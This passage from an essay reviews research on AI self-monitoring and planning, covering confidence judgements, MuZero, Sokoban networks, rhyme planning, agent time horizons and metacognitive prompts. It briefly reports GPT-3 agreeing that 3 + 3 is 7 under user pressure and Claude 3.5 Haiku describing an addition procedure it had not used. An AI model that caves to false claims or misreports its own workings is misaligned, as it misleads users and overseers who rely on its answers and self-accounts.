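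That prediction is a judgement about a judgement, since the sentence is about the world, the score is about the sentence, and the prediction is about the scores. But a good *Z* does not show that the model has examined its confidence. If half its answers have a faithfulness of 0.6 and the other half 0.8, a model that always predicts 0.7 will get a *Z* of 0.99 every time. A model could also learn that its scores tend to be faithful when questions are easy, and predict from the question alone. Such predictions can still be useful in training, which aims to produce better confidence scores, but a test of whether the model has examined its confidence would have to exclude them.

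### Nested beliefs in stories

Language models do well on some tests of nested thoughts. Winnie Street and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 matched adults overall on questions about characters' nested beliefs, and did better than them at six levels of nesting. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4, and a survey by Liu and colleagues describes later findings on models' understanding of other minds as mixed.

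Even a perfect score would not show nested self-monitoring. If a question asks what Anna thinks Ben believes about Clara's plan, the thinkers are all characters, and the evidence about them is in the story. A model has to keep track of who knows what, much as a calculator keeps track of nested brackets, but it need not represent any of its own states. A test of nested self-monitoring would have to include one of the model's own thoughts, and the model's answer would have to depend on that thought. Human studies of confidence have the opposite limitation, because people judge themselves but may not be nesting anything.

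### Layers and written text

The number of layers in a network limits how many steps that depend on one another it can take while producing one token, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, has 64 layers. If the network had to finish an answer before evaluating it, and finish that evaluation before evaluating the evaluation, it might run out of layers.

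This limit probably doesn't prevent models from reaching a third level. People seem to need only three or four levels when they judge themselves, and if a judgement about confidence is just a finer judgement of confidence, it may need no extra steps. A model can also get round the limit by writing a sentence such as "I am 80 per cent sure", because it then starts again at the first layer with those words as input.

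Writing lets a model repeat a process on its own output, but the model may not treat that output as its own thought. To doubt its own estimate, it must at least distinguish "80 per cent" in its own reply from the same figure in somebody else's email. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested for this distinction in 25 open-weight models by putting the same text into a conversation as the model's own message, a user's message or a system message, which normally contains the developer's instructions. In 13 models, the activations distinguished the model's own message from the other two. Seven of these 13 could also identify the message as their own, but none of the other 12 could.

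The researchers then replaced the mark with the activations for a user's message in six of the models, testing one of them both with and without a reasoning trace. In every test, the model claimed its own message in at most 7 per cent of trials. The recognition therefore depends on an internal state. But the model is recognising a role in the conversation, because the text did not have to be something it had written. A model might disown or defend an estimate that a researcher had inserted into its side of the conversation.

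Models also don't necessarily improve their thinking by rereading it. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites findings from 2023 and 2024 that repeated self-criticism stopped helping after a few rounds, and that models without outside feedback sometimes did worse after revising their reasoning. Those models are old, but the results show that a model can repeatedly review its own reasoning without monitoring it effectively.

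### Programs that contain their own description

Zhang and colleagues have a more demanding standard in mind. They ask what an AI system would need in order to go on improving itself without outside help. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To improve itself completely and without help, a system must be able to obtain an adequate description of itself, simulate what it would do, and change the description.
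2. Programs that can do this are possible.
3. Current language models monitor and describe themselves in some ways, but there is no evidence that they have complete access to their own workings or the power to change them.
4. Current models therefore have only "quasi-introspection".

The second premise rests on a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s, his second recursion theorem. Let φ*ₑ* be the function that program *e* computes, and let *f* be any computable rule that turns one program into another. The theorem guarantees that there is a program *e* for which

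φ*ₑ* = φ*_f(e)*

Suppose *f* turns any program *e* into a new program that simulates *e* for a thousand steps and reports the result. According to the theorem, some program *e* behaves exactly like the new program made from it, so *e* simulates itself for a thousand steps and reports the result. The same reasoning applies to any other computable use of a program's description, such as counting its instructions.

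Self-reference of this kind does not require an infinite series of descriptions within descriptions. The instruction that copies itself avoids this by using one piece of text twice, first as something to follow and then as something to copy. The mathematician John von Neumann found the same two-part design when he asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. His machine has a working part and a tape that describes it.

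The theorem shows that introspective programs can exist, but not whether any particular network is one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the verdict on current models is an assessment of their architecture that does not follow from the theorem alone. They list incomplete access to the model's own workings, one-way processing through the layers and limited depth as possible obstacles. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement, so even a system with a complete description of itself could not always tell which changes to make.

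The standard of complete self-description has little bearing on planning and deliberation. People have no access to a description of their own neurons, so by this standard they too have only quasi-introspection, but they can still think that a belief may be false. An agent that could open the file containing its own weights would have a complete description of its network, but it might be no better at noticing that a step in its plan depends on a guess.

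### What a proper test would need

A test for models could start from Sherman and Seth's design. A model would answer two questions, state its confidence in each answer, and then choose which confidence rating to trust. The two ratings would have to be equal, or the model could succeed by picking the higher one. Suppose that when a model states 80 per cent confidence, it is right 95 per cent of the time in geography and 65 per cent in medicine. Given one question from each subject, a model that chose at random would pick a right answer 80 per cent of the time. If its choices reflected where its confidence is reliable, it would pick the geography answer and be right 95 per cent of the time.

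The model might choose geography merely because medical questions are hard for everybody. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, show that this problem is serious for ordinary confidence judgments. They asked 20 leading models about their confidence on six benchmarks and checked whether models that differed in confidence also differed in performance. Once they removed the items on which all the models agreed, the relationship between confidence and performance collapsed. Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because reasoning models tried to solve the problems before reporting their confidence. A test would therefore need questions on which models differ, and would have to prevent a model from working out the answer again.

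Researchers could go further by creating the unreliability themselves. They would train several copies of one model to be overconfident, each about a different randomly chosen topic, such as rivers or operas, without describing this to the copies. Each copy would then have to choose between equal confidence ratings of its own, and do the same for another copy whose answers it could read. If the copy trained to be overconfident about rivers distrusted its own ratings on that topic but not the other copy's, general knowledge about which topics are difficult could not explain the result.

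Success would show that the copy knows a lasting fact about itself, much as the weak students do. To test whether it can also judge its confidence at a given moment, researchers could find the activations that determine its stated confidence and disturb them on some trials without changing its answer. If it can, it should rate its confidence as less reliable on those trials, even when the number it states is the same.

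Failure would be harder to interpret. A model that could detect its overconfidence about rivers might lower its confidence on that topic, leaving no overconfident ratings for it to flag. Researchers would therefore have to record a quick first rating, let the model revise it, and check whether the revision corrected the errors they had introduced. If it did, they would still have to find out whether the model had evaluated its first rating or had only reprocessed the question.

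## Whether planning in AI systems depends on self-monitoring

Some AI systems already plan, or seem to. If planning requires thoughts about thoughts, either these systems think about their own thoughts or what they do is not planning.

One reply is that AI systems do not plan. Davidson's argument implies this for any system without the concept of belief, because on his view such a system has no beliefs about the results of its actions. Another is that AI systems do have the required capacity to think about their own thoughts. Fleig-Goldstein comes closest to this reply in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (2026), where he argues that planning requires the ability to change strategy when one's own limits change, and that language models can do this to some extent. But this is a weaker requirement than thinking about one's own thoughts.

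The remaining reply is that planning does not require thoughts about one's own thoughts. Patrick Butlin, whom Fleig-Goldstein cites, argued in 2024 that a system can act for a reason if it learns from rewards and uses a model of its environment. Bogdan also concedes that apes and young children may plan without metamentation, which lends support to this reply.

### A program built to search and a network that learned to plan

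MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is the clearest case of an AI system that plans. As Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, explain, it searches a model of its environment for the actions with the best long-run consequences. The method is called Monte Carlo tree search. In a simplified version, the program repeatedly examines whichever move has the highest score on

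average value so far + *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *P* is how promising the move looked at first, *n* is how often the search has tried it, and *N* is the total number of tries across all moves in that position. Suppose *P* is 0.5 for two moves. Move A has an average value of 0.6 after eight tries, and move B has 0.5 after one try. A scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 3/9 = 0.77, and B scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 3/2 = 1.25. The search tries B next because it has tried B only once.

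Like the list in the office example, these counts guide the search without representing any estimate as possibly false. MuZero compares the predicted outcomes of possible actions before it acts, so it plans, and it does so without metarepresentation.

MuZero's designers gave it a search procedure, but researchers have also found plans inside a network that had to learn any planning for itself. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. The network runs its three layers three times before each move. Its developers trained it through rewards, without giving it a model of the game.

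Bush and colleagues say a network plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Together, the probes' predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. In one example, the network formed an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one because the first would not have worked. The network built routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

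A concurrent study shared an author with theirs and borrowed from their probe design. In that study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a probe could predict at least 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps ahead. When they altered the network's activations to point a box in a different direction, the network pushed it that way about 49 per cent of the time. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent. The network was therefore using the plan that the probes had found. It also tended to resist changes that would have trapped a box, so its response depended partly on whether a change to the plan made sense.

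Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025) found that the network's connections encode how each action changes a position. The network has therefore learned part of a model of the game, so it is hard to argue that it only follows habits.

However, nobody has found the network comparing complete plans. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan in their 2024 study and did not find one, though they have little confidence that none exists. The network may repair a single plan instead of choosing among several. This is reason to doubt that it searches as MuZero does, but a planner that drops a route because it leads nowhere is still choosing by the route's outcome.

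This planner's training used reward prediction errors to adjust its connections. If Shea is right that those errors are metarepresentations, then metarepresentations helped to produce the planner. But the trained network can plan with its connections fixed, when those errors are no longer being calculated.

### Pacing to gain time

At the start of a level, the Sokoban network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it does this because the extra steps give it time to improve its plan.

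The rewards can make circling worthwhile. The network earns 1 point for each box on a target and 10 for finishing, and loses 0.1 for each step. If it solves a level in 30 steps, it gets 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points. If it leaves one box stuck and wanders until the limit of 120 steps, it gets 3 − 12 = −9. The difference is 20 points, so losing 0.4 points to a four-step circle is worthwhile if the circle raises the chance of success by more than 2 percentage points. Russell and Wefald's formula for the value of a computation would support the same choice, but the network does not need to calculate it.

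The researchers compared the plan the probe read from the network with what the network later did. On a standard measure of agreement, plans scored 51 per cent when a circle began and 68 per cent at the same stage of other episodes. Plans also improved faster while the network was circling. So the network tends to circle when its plan is poor. When the researchers made it wait for six steps at the start, without penalty, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared.

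That last result is important because the board does not change while the network waits. If the network paced only because a level looked hard, it should have paced just as much after waiting. Something inside it must have changed, and the state of its plan is an obvious possibility. But the network may instead have learned to pace during its first few moments on a level, whatever the state of its plan, and those moments may have passed while it waited.

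To separate these explanations, researchers could let the network wait for six steps, then scramble its plan while leaving the board and the rest of the network unchanged. If the network started to pace again, it would be responding to its plan. That would be good evidence of procedural metacognition, Proust's term for monitoring and control without the concept of a thought.

Even then, the monitoring would only make the network plan better, since it forms plans and solves many levels without any extra time. Six free waiting steps raise its success rate by 4.7 per cent, and more than 16 make its performance slightly worse.

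### Words that a language model prepares in advance

A language model produces one token at a time, but it may choose a later word in advance. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call this planning only if the model's internal representation of the later word causes it to write both that word and earlier words that prepare for it.

The second condition excludes many cases in which researchers can read a future word from a model's activations. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin". But it does not need that representation to predict the next word, "is", so this does not count as planning.

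Hanna and Ameisen asked models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", a model must anticipate the word "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", while Qwen3-14B usually chose correctly. The researchers then found features in the models' activations that represented the expected word. Switching these features off made models that had succeeded worse at choosing "an", and making the features five times stronger helped models that had failed do much better.

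A model has to look further ahead to write a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen describe research that Anthropic published in 2025, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to follow the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, and when the researchers changed this representation, the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

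Other models plan for rhymes less than one might expect. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen models on 985 first lines. The larger ones rhymed more than half the time, but they seldom shaped the line to suit the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested three families of models at more than ten sizes. In all of them, a probe at the end of the first line could read information about the coming rhyme, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information. The others continued to rely on the word they had to rhyme with.

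*What's the plan?* (2026) seems to contradict this, since it reports evidence of planning in 23 open-weight models. When the researchers steered the models' activations towards a different rhyme, both the last word and the words before it changed. But steering may make a model prepare for a word when it otherwise would not. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found more planning when they steered models towards a word in prose. Models may therefore have mechanisms for planning that often go unused.

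None of this requires a model to represent its own plan as a plan. According to Hanna and Ameisen, the features for "accountant" and "rabbit" appear simply to represent those words, and are active in other contexts too. They do not specifically mark words the model intends to write. In the "accountant" example, the model may not compare alternatives, so it barely meets the definition of planning used here. The case against planning is therefore stronger for these language model examples than for MuZero.

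### The length of tasks that agents complete

Agents built on language models carry out much longer tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the research organisation METR updates as it tests new systems, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

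In January, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR estimated a horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. The tasks mostly test software work, and their length is the time a human expert needs to complete them, so the figures do not measure how long an agent can work without supervision.

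Planning helps with long tasks, but success on them doesn't show how far ahead an agent planned. An agent might finish a long programming job by repeatedly making a change and reading the error message. Similarly, a person can find her way out of a wood by walking downhill until she meets a road, without thinking about any later part of the walk.

AI agents seem to rely heavily on writing when they plan. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models can do without writing out a chain of thought. Across 43 benchmarks, GPT-5.5 and similar models answered questions that take people about three minutes, with 50 per cent reliability. METR's time horizons are much longer, though they are based on different tasks, so the two can't be compared exactly. But writing may help only by storing intermediate results, which doesn't require a model to think about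 its own thoughts.

### Checking and backtracking in reasoning traces

Reasoning traces often contain sentences that look like self-monitoring, such as a remark that an answer must be wrong. In 2025, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues studied whether such habits help models learn. They trained two small models, a Qwen model and a Llama model, on a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved much more. Before this training, it already checked its results, went back after a dead end, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target, while Llama rarely did any of these.

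When the researchers first showed Llama examples of these habits, it caught up. Examples that ended in wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, so Llama benefited from learning a way of working rather than solutions. This supports the weaker claim that checking and backtracking help a system learn to solve problems. But backtracking can also help by making a model try more possibilities. A search program also goes back from dead ends, without having to think that it was mistaken.

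*First Try Matters* (Liwei Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined traces from eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematical problems. Once a model had reached an answer, further reflection mostly confirmed it rather than changing it. Training on traces with more reflection mainly improved the first answer. Cutting the later reflection short saved 24.5 per cent of the tokens and lowered accuracy by less than 3 per cent.

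A model can check its answers well and still rarely change them. If its first answer is right nine times in ten, a perfect checker would change only a tenth of its answers. The better test is how well the model recovers from a bad start. *Before you ‹think›, monitor* (Oh, 2025) cites a finding by Luo and colleagues that performance falls by nearly 20 per cent when a model begins with poor reasoning, and that later checking recovers little of the loss. Liu and colleagues cite research in which reasoning models reinforced their own errors while reflecting on them.

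### Prompts based on theories of metacognition

Oh wanted to know whether models would do better if they monitored a problem before trying to solve it. He turned Flavell's account of how people monitor their thinking into a series of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B:

1. The model reads a problem and rates its difficulty, *D*, from 0 to 1.
2. It chooses one of 20 strategies and solves the problem. It may use up to 400 + 400*D* tokens, so a problem rated 0.5 gets 600.
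3. It scores its solution from 0 to 1 for coherence, plausibility, consistency and whether it answers the question.
4. If the average score is at least 0.85, it stops. Otherwise, it reconsiders the difficulty and tries again, up to a limit of three attempts.

With Oh's method, the model solved 75.4 per cent of 659 school mathematics problems correctly. It scored 68.4 per cent with Self-Refine, in which it criticised and revised its own answers, and 67.1 per cent when it generated several solutions and checked them. Oh's method needed fewer attempts than Self-Refine but took 37.5 per cent longer.

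The gain may not come from monitoring. GPT-4, a stronger model, wrote the 20 strategies, and a list of good strategies could help even if the difficulty ratings were useless. Oh did not compare his method with a plain prompt that just asks for the answer. *Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) later made this comparison with a slightly older Llama model, which got 80.7 per cent of problems from the same collection right with a plain prompt. The studies differ in other ways, but Oh's prompts may have recovered only part of the accuracy that the other elaborate methods lost relative to a plain prompt.

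Elenjical and colleagues based their own prompts on Ann Brown's description of how people regulate their learning. The model had to plan, monitor its work as it went along, and evaluate the result. They compared this with a plain prompt and with an instruction to reason step by step. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Llama-3-8B: plain | Step by step | Brown's cycle | Qwen3-8B: plain | Step by step | Brown's cycle |
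|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 80.71 | 77.98 | 69.55 | 91.72 | 90.89 | 91.65 |
| Predicting a program's output | 5.25 | 25.62 | 5.12 | 55.50 | 55.75 | 55.88 |
| Correcting errors | 52.91 | 75.02 | 68.14 | 79.03 | 82.15 | 82.56 |
| Resisting common misconceptions | 49.57 | 49.82 | 51.16 | 49.94 | 50.06 | 50.67 |

Llama's mathematics score fell by 11 percentage points when it was prompted to monitor itself. The researchers suggest that the instructions distracted it because it had not been trained to reason at length. The prompts made little difference to Qwen, which already reasons before it answers.

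In a study in which people judged pairs of Qwen's traces, the researchers report that the model improved its answer after 50 per cent of errors with Brown's cycle and 16.3 per cent with the other prompts. These figures come from few cases. With 580 pairs and error rates of 4.1 and 7.4 per cent, they correspond to about 12 recoveries from 24 errors and 7 from 43. The errors also occurred in different traces, so one group may have been easier to correct. The result suggests that structured monitoring helps a model find its mistakes, but Qwen did not get more of the school mathematics problems right with it. On much harder competition problems, its score rose slightly, from 4.8 per cent with a plain prompt to 5.9 per cent with the cycle.

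### Weighing options without knowing the weights

Plunkett and colleagues' experiment with flats, refrigerators and holidays helps to show whether a system must know what it cares about before it can deliberate, weighing one thing against another. Before GPT-4o had any training in self-report, its descriptions of the weights behind its choices accounted for only about 29 per cent of the variation in those weights (the square of the correlation, 0.54² = 0.29). After training, they accounted for about 55 per cent.

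The model was already choosing by these weights before anyone trained it to describe them better. So a system can weigh several considerations for and against an option without an accurate view of how much each one counts. Oh cites a simpler example, Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers but, when asked how, described a procedure it had not used.

These cases support the objection to the argument from weighing reasons, that a deliberator can attend to facts about the options and ignore her own desires. They do not settle whether a model could question the weight it gives a feature, as the woman with two job offers did when she asked whether she should care about matching her brother's salary. Plunkett and colleagues' model only had to report how much a feature mattered to its choices, and it could have done that perfectly while still giving weight to something irrelevant.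 Other models fail to act on information they already have about their own uncertainty, so an accurate report would not guarantee a better decision.

### Changing strategy when one's own limits change

Fleig-Goldstein proposes a test that does not rely on a system's self-reports. He starts from the idea that the best strategy depends on a system's limits as well as its goal and surroundings. A rule for choosing chess moves may be excellent for a program that can look five moves ahead but poor for one that can look fifty ahead. If the program is moved to a faster computer and keeps using the old rule, it no longer plays as well as it could.

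He calls the capacity to adjust in such cases meta-reflection. To test for it, researchers choose a goal, change one of the system's limits, and see whether it still performs as well as the new limit allows. Good performance counts only if the change made the task harder or easier, so that the system had to do something different. For example, a person who finishes an exam in 45 minutes instead of an hour has adapted, but someone who does equally well on paper of another colour didn't need to, because the colour doesn't affect the difficulty.

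Fleig-Goldstein thinks meta-reflection is necessary and sufficient for planning in Bratman's sense, because someone with a settled plan has to keep to it when obstacles appear and fill it in as opportunities arise. He finds a limited form of meta-reflection in language models. GPT-3 would often agree that 3 + 3 is 7 if a user insisted, whereas GPT-4 kept to the right answer. But some image generators drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologised, and drew another.

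Fleig-Goldstein's arithmetic example is weak by his own standard. He counts the user's false claim as a new limit because it changes the text the model is processing. But GPT-4 may have developed a stronger tendency to give correct sums, and need not have changed its strategy during the conversation. We would need some sign that it had to work differently to resist the user.

Fleig-Goldstein's test also requires much less than metarepresentation. He accepts that a laptop shows meta-reflection when it enters low-battery mode, even though it may be following a fixed rule that engineers gave it. He is right that such flexibility matters for carrying out a plan, and he does not claim to have found thoughts about thoughts. But if this is what planning requires, AI systems can meet the requirement without thinking about their own minds.

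A version of his test could reveal more about agents. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Researchers would tell an agent, halfway through a long job, that it will soon lose everything except its own notes. If it wrote down its remaining steps, it would be preparing for a limit it had not yet met, though it might only be following common advice about keeping notes. The researchers would therefore look at how it recorded its conclusions so far. Some would be results it had checked and others would be guesses, and after losing the earlier text it could not tell them apart unless its notes distinguished them. An agent that marked its guesses as guesses without being told to would be treating its own conclusions as possibly wrong.
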